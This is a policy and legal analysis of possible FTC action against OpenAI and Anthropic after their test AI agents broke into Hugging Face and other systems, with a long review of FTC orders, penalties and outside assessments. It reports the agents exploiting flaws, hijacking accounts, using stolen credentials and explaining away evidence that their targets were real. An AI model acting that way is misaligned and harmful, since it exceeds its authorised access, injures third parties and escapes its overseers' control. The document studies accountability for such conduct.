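In its 30 July account of its incidents, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its generally available models "would have blocked the behaviors identified". This statement would suit a deception case better than any of OpenAI's. Anthropic made it after the incidents, so they can't prove it false as they could an earlier promise. But it is an express claim about the product customers use, and Anthropic made it when those customers had reason to worry.

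A reasonable business customer would conclude that the Claude it paid for would not do what the test models had done. Materiality should be easy to prove, since a customer who gives an agent access to its computers needs to know whether the agent might attack somebody else's. The claim also has few qualifications, so it is false if Anthropic's safeguards would have missed even one of the three break-ins.

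Only Anthropic has the evidence to show whether its claim about its safeguards is true. The company found the incidents on 24 July and published its account six days later. It had time to run the records of the six test runs through its safeguards and count how many actions they blocked, but its post does not describe such a check. OpenAI reported in August that it had run one of its safeguards on some records from the Hugging Face incident, and that the safeguard would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. If Anthropic ran a similar check before publishing and got the result it described, the FTC has no case. If it relied on its engineers' general understanding of the safeguards, the FTC could call the claim unsubstantiated, even if later tests proved the engineers right.

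Anthropic's lawyers would say that the claim was well founded. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes safeguards that check Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block activities such as developing malware. Those are the kinds of things the test models had done. The lawyers would also stress the words "generally available", because the claim doesn't cover the partners who use a model called Claude Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards.

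The FTC might also compare Anthropic's two accounts. In July the company thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. By the end of August it described them as "a failure of operational security" and as two alignment problems: the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had called its first account its current understanding and promised to update it, so the change looks more like progress in an investigation than deception. Internal messages from late July would show whether anyone had already reached the August conclusion.

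### Hugging Face was injured but not misled

The analysis so far barely involves Hugging Face, though its systems suffered the intrusion and its staff had to deal with the consequences. There is no sign that Hugging Face relied on anything OpenAI had written about security, and it would have been just as exposed if it had read and fully believed the December post. A deception charge would protect OpenAI's customers, whom the incident apparently did not harm.

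Unfairness fits these facts more naturally, because it depends on a substantial, unavoidable and unjustified injury rather than on what the company said. The victims don't have to be the company's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld an unfairness case against a company whose website let people create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts, and many of the victims had never dealt with the company.

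#### Injury

Injury would be the hardest part to prove. Hugging Face had to spend money investigating the intrusion and replacing stolen credentials, but the FTC would still have to persuade a court to treat a well-funded technology company as a consumer. Small businesses have counted as consumers in earlier cases. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". Unfairness doesn't require malice, but Hugging Face would be a less persuasive witness because it has been forgiving.

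The FTC might do better to look for individual victims. The agents took over Hugging Face users' accounts in May and used other people's login details in July. OpenAI also found that they had entered four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. Some of those people may have lost data or spent hours securing their accounts. In *Neovi* the court accepted that victims were substantially injured even if they eventually got their money back, partly because recovering it took time and effort. But the FTC may need to find many more victims than these few account holders.

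#### Avoidability and benefits

Hugging Face could hardly have avoided the intrusion, since it did not know about OpenAI's test and the agents used previously unknown flaws. The individual account holders are in a weaker position. OpenAI described their login details as already exposed on the internet, so its lawyers would argue that the account holders could have protected themselves by keeping those details private. FTC staff would reply that leaving login details exposed is not consent to a break-in. A court might accept that, but carelessness by the victims would make the case less attractive.

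OpenAI would then cite the benefits of testing. A developer must know how well its models can hack before it can decide which safeguards they need, and a model that refuses every task reveals very little. This is a good defence of running the test, but it does not explain why OpenAI ran it without monitors. The relevant benefit is whatever OpenAI gained by leaving them out, which may have been little more than speed. If the emails described by the *New York Times* show executives refusing to slow down after a specific warning, they would help the FTC much more here than in a deception case, where the company's state of mind is mostly irrelevant.

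The lawyers would also reply that the employees' warnings concerned models that OpenAI wanted to release on time, while the model behind most of the intrusion was never due for release. The FTC would need the emails themselves to find out which tests the employees meant.

#### Which charge to bring

On these facts, unfairness is the stronger charge against OpenAI if the FTC can prove substantial injury to consumers. The company's August account supplies much of the evidence about what went wrong. Deception requires less proof of harm, but each of OpenAI's statements has a serious weakness as the basis for a deception claim, and the most specific statement was probably about a different danger. The FTC could plead both, using the December post mainly to show that OpenAI knew which controls it needed.

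In Anthropic's case, by contrast, deception would be easier to charge than unfairness. An unfairness charge would raise an additional dispute over responsibility, because the internet access came from a mistake in a testing partner's environment, although Anthropic has accepted that it should have checked. The FTC would also have to show that the three organisations, or the people whose data they held, had suffered substantial injury. A deception charge based on Anthropic's claim that Claude's normal safeguards would have blocked the attacks would not require the FTC to settle either question. An investigator could begin by requesting any tests Anthropic had run on those safeguards before it published the claim on 30 July.

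## What an FTC order can require, and how independent assessments have worked

Even if the FTC proved a charge against a developer, it usually couldn't fine the company for a first deception, and since 2021 it has been much harder for the agency to get customers' money back. Its main remedy is an order that binds the company for years. Many of these orders require independent assessments, in which an outside assessor reports periodically on the company's compliance programme. Google and Facebook have both been under such orders for more than a decade, and the early assessments missed serious problems at both companies.

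### Settling or going to trial

A company that settles with the FTC gives up its right to challenge the order later, but avoids a trial and a public finding that it broke the law. When Facebook settled for the second time, in 2019, it neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which put most of the terms into force. The FTC benefits too, because a company may agree to terms that a court would not impose.

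LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, refused to settle an FTC case about its data security. The FTC issued its complaint in August 2013. An administrative law judge dismissed the case, the full Commission reversed that decision in July 2016, and a federal appeals court threw out the Commission's order in June 2018. LabMD won, but it had already gone out of business. A large AI developer could easily survive five years of litigation, which would give it a stronger position in settlement talks than most companies the FTC sues.

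The FTC can bring a case before its own tribunal or in federal court. In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Judge Tjoflat (2018) reasoned that the choice should not affect the outcome, since both apply the same law and the same appeals court reviews their decisions. But the choice does affect how the FTC can enforce the order. The lawyer Megan Gray (2018) explains the difference in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*. If a company violates one of the FTC's own administrative orders, the Justice Department normally sues for civil penalties and only has to show that a violation is more likely than not. If the company violates a court's order, the FTC can ask the judge to hold it in contempt, but needs "clear and convincing" evidence.

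Federal court is the better choice against a fraudster who might disappear with customers' money, because a judge can freeze assets within days. An AI developer is unlikely to disappear, so the FTC would probably prefer an administrative order, which is easier to enforce with fines.

### What a first violation costs

For decades, the FTC could ask courts to make companies repay their customers even when it could not seek fines. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for a permanent injunction, and courts had interpreted this as also allowing them to order repayment. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* explains that these courts relied on older Supreme Court decisions about judges' general powers. In 2019 one appeals court reversed its position, so the Supreme Court took up the question.

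In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) doesn't authorise a court to order payments for past conduct, because an injunction governs future conduct. The ruling reversed a district court's order that Scott Tucker, whose companies made payday loans on allegedly deceptive terms, pay $1.27 billion. The Court told the FTC to take its policy arguments to Congress, which has not restored the power.

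The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19 of the Act, but the process is slow. The agency must first get a final administrative order, then sue in federal court and show that a reasonable person would have known the company's conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC can prove that a developer's broken safety promise was deceptive without showing bad faith, but it would probably need to show something close to bad faith to win refunds. A developer that sincerely believed its testing claim might therefore have to correct the claim but be allowed to keep the subscription money.

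The FTC can sometimes get civil penalties without a previous order against the same company. Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* lists two such situations, a knowing violation of an FTC rule and a "penalty offense". To prove a penalty offense, the FTC has to show that the company knew the FTC had already found the same practice unlawful in a case against someone else. Only litigated orders count, so the FTC can't rely on its settlements with DoNotPay, Evolv and other sellers of AI products. It would have to litigate at least one case about AI testing claims before it could seek penalties from another developer on this basis.

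A company can also agree to pay in a settlement, as DoNotPay did. But AMG weakened the FTC's bargaining position, because a company has less reason to offer money that a court could not order it to pay.

### What breaking an order costs

An order makes the next violation much more expensive. The eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* lists a maximum civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, in force since January 2025. Agencies normally raise their penalties every January, but the Federal Maritime Commission (2026) explained in June that it was keeping its 2025 penalties because there was no cost-of-living adjustment for 2026. The FTC's maximum should therefore also be unchanged.

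The total penalty depends mostly on how a court counts violations. Suppose an order forbids a developer to misrepresent its safety testing, and the developer then keeps a false claim about that testing on its website for 30 days. If the court treats this as a continuing violation, each day counts separately and the maximum is 30 × $53,088, or about $1.6 million. If the developer instead emails the claim to 100,000 subscribers and the court counts each email as a separate violation, the maximum is 100,000 × $53,088, or about $5.3 billion.

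Courts rarely award anything near the second kind of total. In 1981, a federal appeals court decided a case against the publisher Reader's Digest in which each of nearly 18 million letters counted as a violation of an FTC order. The penalty was $1.75 million, about ten cents a letter. Judges consider factors such as the company's good faith, the harm it caused and its ability to pay. Gray calls the threat of enormous penalties "often overblown" and adds that the Constitution may also limit such penalties.

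Google was the first large technology company to pay for breaking a privacy order. In its 2011 settlement over Buzz, it had agreed not to misrepresent how much control people had over their information. The FTC then alleged that Google placed tracking cookies on the computers of people using Apple's Safari browser after telling them it would not. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved a settlement in which Google paid $22.5 million, about four hours of its 2012 revenue.

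Facebook's penalty was more than 200 times larger. Its first settlement with the FTC, which became final in 2012, included no fine, as Network Computing's *FTC Confirms Facebook Privacy Settlement, Sans Fines* reported. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated that order by misrepresenting how far users could control their data and what it shared with outside companies, and by failing to maintain the privacy programme it had promised. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year, according to the FTC (2019).

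An order could also make deception easier to prove. Facebook's order forbids the company from misrepresenting "in any manner" how well it protects people's information, and doesn't say that the misrepresentation must be material. If an order used the same wording about safety testing, the FTC could argue that it no longer had to show that a false claim affected what customers bought, which is the hardest part of a case about a claim in a safety framework.

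The same part of Facebook's order covers false claims about following any privacy programme run by a government or an industry body. An equivalent term for an AI developer would cover false claims about following the Joint Commitment.

### What an order cannot require

The FTC has a lot of freedom in writing an order, but the terms must bear a reasonable relation to the violation. The Supreme Court set this test in *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), about coats sold under the name "Alpacuna", which falsely suggested that they contained vicuña wool. The FTC had banned the name entirely, and the Court sent the case back for the agency to consider whether a clear explanation next to the name would be enough.

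An order can still cover more than the original violation. Lawyers call this "fencing in". In an online question-and-answer session about Google Buzz, the FTC (2011) explained that fencing in lets it address concerns beyond the specific facts of a complaint. *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965) involved a television commercial in which a shaving cream appeared to soften sandpaper enough for a razor to shave it. The "sandpaper" was actually sand on plexiglass. The Supreme Court let the FTC forbid similar undisclosed tricks in advertisements for the company's other products.

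By this reasoning, if a developer lied about outside testing of one model, an order could probably cover testing claims about all its models. A ban on training larger models would be much harder to justify, because the company could stop lying about its tests without stopping its research. If the FTC proved that the company had no working test programme, a requirement to create one would be easier to defend.

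The second limit comes from the LabMD case. An employee in LabMD's billing department had the file-sharing program LimeWire on her computer, against company policy. This exposed a 1,718-page file containing the personal information of 9,300 people, including Social Security numbers and codes for medical tests. The FTC alleged that LabMD's security was inadequate in many ways and ordered it to set up a programme "reasonably designed" to protect people's information.

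The appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because it did not forbid any specific act. In the court's opinion, Judge Tjoflat imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD had left out some security measure, x. The two sides' experts would disagree about whether a reasonable programme needed x, and the judge would have no way to tell from the order who was right. If the judge sided with the FTC, the agency could come back for measure y and then z, and the court would end up managing LabMD's business.

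The LabMD decision binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. It also concerned an unfairness charge and an order that the company had fought. A company that signs a consent order gives up its right to appeal, although it might still argue that a term is too vague to support a fine. LabMD still led the FTC to review its standard terms and begin giving companies clearer instructions, as Fox Rothschild's *FTC Brings Clarity To Its Data Security Enforcement Orders* describes.

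Facebook's second order still requires "appropriate" safeguards, but it also tells the company to run regular automated scans for passwords stored in readable form. A judge doesn't need to hear from rival experts to decide whether Facebook ran the scans. An order telling an AI developer to "test each model adequately before release" would have the same defect as LabMD's order. A court could much more easily enforce a requirement to complete a named set of tests and record the results before the release date.

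### The assessment clause

The FTC has too few staff to inspect every company under an order, so since the early 2000s it has required many of them to hire and pay an outside assessor. At first these assessments covered only data security. According to the FTC, Google's Buzz settlement was the first to require a comprehensive privacy programme, and it also required independent privacy audits for 20 years.

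The table compares the clause in five orders. GoDaddy, which hosts websites, settled charges that it had misled customers about how well it protected them. The FTC finalized the order in May 2025, after Andrew Ferguson became chairman.

| Order | What the assessor reviews | Who chooses the assessor | Schedule | Who must certify compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (2011) | Privacy programme | Google, with FTC approval | After about six months, then every two years for 20 years | Nobody |
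| Facebook (2012) | Privacy programme | Facebook, with FTC approval | Same | Nobody |
| Facebook (2019 settlement) | Privacy programme | Facebook, with approval from independent directors and the FTC | Same | The chief executive and compliance officers, every quarter and every year |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Information security programme | Rite Aid | An initial report, then every two years | The chief executive, every year |
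| GoDaddy (2025) | Information security programme | GoDaddy, with FTC approval | An initial report, then every two years | A senior manager, every year |

In the early orders, the assessor applied a fairly loose standard. The assessor had to be a qualified, independent professional and follow "procedures and standards generally accepted in the profession". It also had to certify that the company's controls were working well enough to provide "reasonable assurance" that people's information was protected. The FTC's order against LabMD used almost the same words.

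The company sent the first report to the FTC automatically, but under Google's order and Facebook's first order it sent later reports only if the agency asked. The FTC has released only heavily redacted versions of the assessments to the public, although Congress can get the full text. Gray questions whether the law requires so many redactions and argues that publication would make assessors more careful about their reputations.

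The FTC's order against Rite Aid concerned the pharmacy chain's use of AI facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, that employees followed or searched innocent customers, sometimes in front of their families, and that Rite Aid had never tested the system's accuracy before using it. The settlement banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them.

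The order, the FTC's best-known about an AI system, also sets detailed rules for any future biometric system, but the independent assessments cover only Rite Aid's information security. Nobody outside the company has to report periodically on whether its AI works. Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid over Facial Recognition* notes that the company must cooperate with the security assessor and provide relevant material.

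### What the early assessments missed

FTC officials expected a lot from these assessments. In 2012 David Vladeck, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, described them as a way to make sure that Google and Facebook were keeping the promises in their privacy policies. Another official predicted that an audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. When the Commission approved Facebook's first order, it wrote in its *Statement of the Commission* (2012) that the company would have to "live up to its promises and submit to privacy audits".

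The public versions of the reports describe more limited checks. Gray found that Google's assessor had checked seven general points, such as whether the company had a written privacy programme, employees working on it and a process for assessing risks. The assessor confirmed, for instance, that Google had published a privacy policy and trained some of its staff. The redacted version of the first report was 22 pages long, although it covered products as different as search, email and YouTube.

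Gray mainly criticises the assessment method. PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), the accounting firm that assessed both companies, used an attestation, in which the company's managers first make formal statements about their controls (management assertions) and the assessor then looks for evidence to support them. In the worst case, managers declare that their privacy programme is reasonable and the assessor certifies it on the basis of that declaration. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* similarly distinguishes an audit, which measures a company against criteria set in advance, from an assessment, which can let the company choose its own criteria.

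An expert Gray quotes uses passwords to show what an assessment can miss. An assessor might check that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor would try to create an account with a weak one. The FTC's privacy cases usually arise from problems that a company overlooked or failed to explain, so asking managers what they believe about their controls is a poor way to find such problems.

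Gray also identified several omissions. Google's first assessment covered the period of the Safari violation, but its public version does not mention the violation. A later assessment excluded Google's phone business, Motorola, for more than a year after Google bought it. The assessors also do not appear to have listed the privacy promises that the companies made outside their official policies, for example in videos, and checked whether the companies kept them. This last omission is especially relevant to AI developers, which make safety claims in many places.

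Her evidence is limited because she worked from redacted documents, and the full reports may have contained more testing than she could see. IAPP mentions that she had worked at the FTC and was by then at DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google. But the Facebook case soon gave her criticism much more support.

#### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, obtained information about up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never dealt with it. The information came from a researcher whose personality quiz app collected data about the Facebook users who took the quiz and about their friends.

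PwC reviewed Facebook's privacy programme for the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and found its controls adequate, as Renda reported for Courthouse News. Facebook had learned about the misuse of its users' data in December 2015, but Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* notes that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC. Either PwC assessed the programme without knowing a key fact about it, or PwC knew about the misuse and evidently did not think it changed the conclusion.

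PwC's favourable report did not protect Facebook from the $5 billion penalty. The FTC had earlier sued the identity-protection company LifeLock for violating an order, even though outside assessors had approved parts of its security. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen objected that the FTC should not fault a company whose security an assessor had approved. LifeLock agreed to pay $100 million in 2015. The FTC was right not to treat an assessment as a defence, because otherwise companies would have an incentive to look for the least demanding assessor.

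Rite Aid was under a 2010 data-security order that required an outside audit every two years. According to the FTC, the company still failed to supervise its service providers properly and conducted many of its security reviews of them orally, without keeping adequate records. A competent assessor should have been able to find that problem by asking to see the records.

The FTC has occasionally acted against a company over the assessment itself. Upromise, which helped families save for university, paid $500,000 in 2017 after the agency alleged, among other things, that its assessments had been too narrow. The new order required Upromise to get the FTC's approval for the assessor and for the scope and design of each assessment. The agency had therefore already written a stronger clause before the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

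### What the 2019 Facebook settlement changed

Facebook's second order dealt with many of Gray's criticisms. It forbids the assessor to rely primarily on what managers say. The assessor must identify gaps and weaknesses in the programme, list the documents, tests and interviews behind each finding, and explain why that evidence is sufficient. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor, so concealing another incident like Cambridge Analytica would itself violate the order.

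The order also changed who oversees the assessor. Facebook had to create a privacy committee of independent directors, which must approve the choice of assessor and can block the company from removing it. This prevents Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, from dismissing an assessor over an embarrassing report. The committee meets the assessor at least four times a year, partly without managers present.

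The FTC now receives every assessment within ten days of its completion, unless the agency decides otherwise. It can also get the assessor's working papers, and the assessor can't withhold them as confidential or as trade secrets. Facebook must tell the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming that an outside company misused the data of 500 or more users, and must keep sending updates until it has fixed the problem.

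Under the order, Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch. For riskier products, it must write down which safeguards it considered and why it rejected any of them. The assessor gets these records every quarter. Zuckerberg must personally certify the company's compliance, and a false certification could expose him to civil and criminal penalties.

Commissioners Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter voted against the settlement. Chopra argued that it did little to change Facebook's business model or hold its executives responsible. The order also left out Gray's boldest suggestion, that the FTC hire and direct the assessor itself and make the company pay. Facebook still chooses the assessor, which depends on it for fees, though the directors and the FTC can veto the choice.

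Gray discusses one legal obstacle to her idea, the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, which restricts how a federal agency can use money Congress has not given it. She argues that the Act would not prevent a company from paying for work that an order requires. The FTC came close to this model in its 2016 settlement with Herbalife, a nutritional supplement company. The FTC had to approve the independent auditor's work plan and budget, and could dismiss the auditor.

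### Whether the changes worked

The earliest positive evidence came from Facebook itself, which wrote in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) that the settlement had already changed how it worked and built products. It has since reported spending billions of dollars on its privacy programme. That shows the order was expensive, but a company can spend heavily on compliance without protecting its users any better.

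The new assessor found several gaps and weaknesses in the programme in its first report. The FTC disclosed these findings in May 2023 and said the weaknesses were serious enough to pose substantial risks to the public. It also accused the company, by then called Meta, of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app. Meta dismissed the FTC's action as a political stunt.

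The critical report suggests that the assessments had improved. PwC had given Facebook a favourable opinion during the worst privacy failure in the company's history, while the new assessor found problems within the first six months of the new programme. The FTC also received the report without having to ask for it. But the findings also suggest that a $5 billion penalty and a much stricter order did not quickly produce a sound privacy programme. Some weaknesses would be normal in a programme that new, and the FTC's public summary does not show how many Meta later fixed.

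The FTC has had difficulty acting on the report. It proposed to tighten the order by banning Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18. The proposal would also have barred Meta from releasing new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no significant gaps. Meta challenged the agency's power to make these changes, before the Commission and in court. The FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025) lists a January 2025 Commission decision on its authority to modify the order, with a separate statement by Ferguson. The agency does not appear to have adopted the changes since then.

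The proposal to pause new products is the closest the FTC has come to giving an assessor a say in whether a company can release a product. If the FTC wanted an assessor to have that say over an AI developer's products, it would do better to negotiate it into the first order than try to add it years later.

Meta has also been changing how it conducts the reviews the order requires. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of product risks, including privacy risks. Meta said people would still review new and complex issues. Automation might make the reviews more consistent, but the assessor would then need to test both the decisions and the software that makes them.

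Stronger FTC control creates a risk that the agency will influence an assessor's conclusions. Twitter, now X, paid $150 million in 2022 for violating an earlier privacy order, and its new order also required independent assessments. In 2023 X asked a federal court to end or change that order, citing testimony from a partner at its former assessor, Ernst & Young, who had felt that FTC staff were trying to influence the firm's conclusions. The court refused, but an assessor could plausibly feel pressure from an agency that can reject it, as well as from a company that pays it. Upromise's approach reduces this problem somewhat because the FTC and the company settle the scope of the tests before anyone knows the results.

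## How likely an order with independent assessments is for an AI developer

An AI developer will come under independent assessment for its safety claims only if the FTC sues at least partly over those claims and obtains an order that requires an outside assessor. The FTC looks more willing to sue than it did a year ago, but its recent orders over AI claims give little reason to expect it to require an assessor.

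### Whether the FTC will sue

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, began as a sceptic. In January 2025, shortly before he took over, FTC staff published a report on partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies. Ferguson objected to a section that speculated about the effects on competition. He quoted his own dissent in the Rytr case, where he had urged the country to give the AI industry "the space to realize its full potential" (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). In April 2026 he told a Senate committee that the agency should not become the "general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*).

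That restraint never covered misrepresentation, which includes false claims about safety testing. *FTC Oversight Hearing* (VanDruff and Cahill, 2026) describes the FTC's approach at the same hearing as continuing to enforce existing law against fraud, misrepresentation and harm to children.

Ferguson's tone hardened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he argued that companies are responsible for what their agents do, criticised language that makes an agent sound like an independent person, and said that "audit trails tell the real story". That month he also questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking exemptions from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Given those suspicions, he has little reason to take a company's safety promises on trust.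 Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC can enforce the Joint Commitment too.

The July 2025 AI Action Plan is a weaker obstacle to such an order than it first appears, because the passage DiResta quotes tells the FTC to review investigations "commenced under the previous administration", and the current investigation began in 2026. The plan also tells the FTC to reconsider orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", which matters more. A developer's lawyers would cite that instruction when negotiating over an expensive assessment. If that failed, they could ask a later Commission to cancel the order, as the present Commission did for Rytr.

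The White House also supports self-policing. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the Joint Commitment as a path towards self-regulation. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). The President could regard a lawsuit as a breach of the Joint Commitment, which he signed. So far he has let the investigation continue. The FTC sent its document demands two weeks after the signing and sought testimony from Anthropic's executives less than two weeks after that.

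The President's view now matters more because the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), as Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026) explains. It left the five-seat Commission with two members, both from the President's party, according to National Law Review. They are unlikely to resist if Trump wants a case against a developer, and he can dismiss anyone who votes for a case he opposes. The ruling therefore makes the outcome harder to predict but doesn't clearly make a case more or less likely.

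A third Republican may soon join them. In November Trump nominated Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection work, and the Senate scheduled a hearing for 1 December. The administration wants its nominees confirmed before Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026). Mufarrige could vote to issue a complaint, but might have to stay out of any trial before the agency's own tribunal. In *Amos Treat v. SEC* (1962), a federal appeals court held that an official who had taken part in an investigation could not later judge the same case as a commissioner.

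Ferguson has a similar problem. He co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body. Curi reported that in October it responded to an incident involving Anthropic and government systems by announcing that AI companies must report and remedy incidents immediately. In *Cinderella Career & Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), a court threw out a Commission decision because the chairman had given a speech that seemed to prejudge the case. Ferguson's general remarks about AI agents probably don't go that far, but a comment about a particular company's guilt might. That risk gives the FTC another reason to settle or to sue in federal court.

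Staffing is also a constraint. Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that he planned to reduce the agency from about 1,300 people to about 1,100. He has also said the FTC will need more resources to enforce a new law on intimate deepfakes, according to MLex's *Ferguson says FTC needs more tools to enforce intimate deepfakes law*. A case against OpenAI or Anthropic would occupy some of the agency's best lawyers for years.

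The chance that the FTC sues a leading developer on any consumer protection ground before Trump's term ends in January 2029 might be roughly 40%. The investigation is serious, and there is enough time for it to lead to a suit. The FTC took 16 months from confirming its Cambridge Analytica investigation to announcing Facebook's $5 billion settlement. But its 2023 investigation of OpenAI has produced no public result, and many other investigations end without one.

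### Whether the case would rest on safety claims

The FTC could sue an AI developer without mentioning safety. Its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic also cover privacy policies, and Curi notes that the agency's powers extend to how companies charge for their services.

A billing case would suit the Commission's priorities better. Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, described those priorities as "pocketbook issues" and cited the FTC's $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon over its subscription practices, which included more than $1.5 billion for consumers. In that case, the FTC used a law on online subscriptions that, unlike Section 5, lets it seek penalties for a first violation. If a developer made a $20 chatbot subscription hard to cancel, the FTC could get a large payment without explaining model testing in court.

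Mufarrige also made an argument about materiality that a developer's lawyers could use. He said privacy is often a "secondary characteristic" of a product, unlike its price or function, so privacy claims may be less likely to matter to consumers. Most subscribers think even less about testing for bioweapons risk. Mufarrige was speaking for himself, and he was arguing that the FTC should find out when such claims matter, but a commissioner who thinks this way would want evidence that customers cared about the developer's safety promises.

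A case about safety promises would have a better chance if it involved children. The FTC's study of companion chatbots will inform its enforcement strategy, according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026). Most of Mufarrige's objection also doesn't apply to claims about teenagers' safety, because safety is not a secondary concern for a parent choosing a chatbot for a child.

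The FTC's past AI actions make a case over some kind of developer claim more plausible. According to the news site Forkast, the agency had brought at least 13 enforcement actions since Operation AI Comply began, all about marketing and none about how the software behaved. The exact number is uncertain because people disagree about what counts as an AI case, but the pattern matches DiResta's account. An FTC lawyer who wanted to act on the 2026 break-ins would therefore have a reason to base the case on what the companies had told customers.

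If the FTC does sue, a reasonable guess is a 45% chance that safety claims, including claims about children, are a substantial part of the case. The chance would be much lower, perhaps 15% to 20%, for a case limited to severe risks such as bioweapons or escaping agents.

### Whether it would end in an order

Most companies settle with the FTC, and OpenAI has said it will "engage constructively" with the agency, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). That statement is weak evidence that OpenAI will settle, because nearly every company under investigation says something similar. Anthropic has a more concrete reason to avoid a long public fight. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors, and it has to disclose serious legal risks to those investors.

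A developer might still fight a proposed 20-year order. Senator Ted Cruz complained at the April hearing that the FTC had "saddled companies and their workers with multi-decade orders" that went far beyond correcting a misdeed, and he wanted to reform them. Cruz chaired the committee, but he will presumably lose that position when Democrats take over. The FTC could shorten its orders without waiting for Congress.

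The change in Congress could also strengthen the FTC's bargaining position. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, has introduced a bill to restore the agency's power to make companies repay customers, which the Supreme Court removed in 2021. VanDruff and Cahill report that Ferguson and the other commissioner, Mark Meador, asked Congress to restore it. A developer that might have to refund several months of subscriptions would be more willing to accept an assessor instead. The bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

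Once the FTC has brought a case over safety claims, the chance of an order is perhaps 80%. The remaining 20% is the chance that the FTC loses in court, the White House changes its mind, or the parties reach a settlement too weak to contain lasting obligations.

### Whether the order would require an outside assessor

Since 2024, the FTC has obtained or proposed orders in nine matters over AI claims: DoNotPay, Rytr, Evolv, IntelliVision, accessiBe, Workado, FBA Machine, Air AI and the sellers of the "Active Listening" advertising service. None of the orders appears to require an independent assessment. The orders mostly forbid the companies from repeating their false claims, make some of them pay, and ban others from selling business opportunities. According to DiResta, the proposed Active Listening orders would make a media company pay $880,000 and two smaller firms $25,000 each, and would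 forbid misrepresentations about the service.

By contrast, independent assessments have been a standard part of the FTC's data-security settlements for two decades. Rite Aid (2023), Marriott (2024) and GoDaddy (2025) all had to accept an outside assessor. So did Zoom (2020), whose case began partly with a false technical claim about encryption. These four well-known orders are only a small sample.

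The FTC's AI and security orders differ because its allegations differed. In most AI cases, it objected to particular claims, and the company could comply by not repeating them. In the security cases, it alleged that the company's safeguards were inadequate, so the order required a programme to fix them and an independent assessor to check it. If a developer falsely advertised four weeks of outside testing, the FTC could order it to stop making that claim. If the FTC alleged that the developer had no working system for testing its models or containing its agents, an assessor would be a natural part of the remedy.

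Suppose the FTC would require an assessor in 80% of cases about a failed safety programme and 10% of cases about a false claim alone. If 35% of safety cases were about a failed programme, the overall chance that the FTC would require an assessor would be 0.35 × 80% + 0.65 × 10%, or about 35%.

A privacy case could also lead to an order requiring independent assessments of an AI developer. The assessor would check how the company protects customers' information and might never look at a model test, just as Rite Aid's assessor reviews its information security but not its facial recognition. The estimate here excludes such orders.

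### Multiplying the steps

Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, so the overall probability is their product:

0.40 × 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.35 ≈ 0.05

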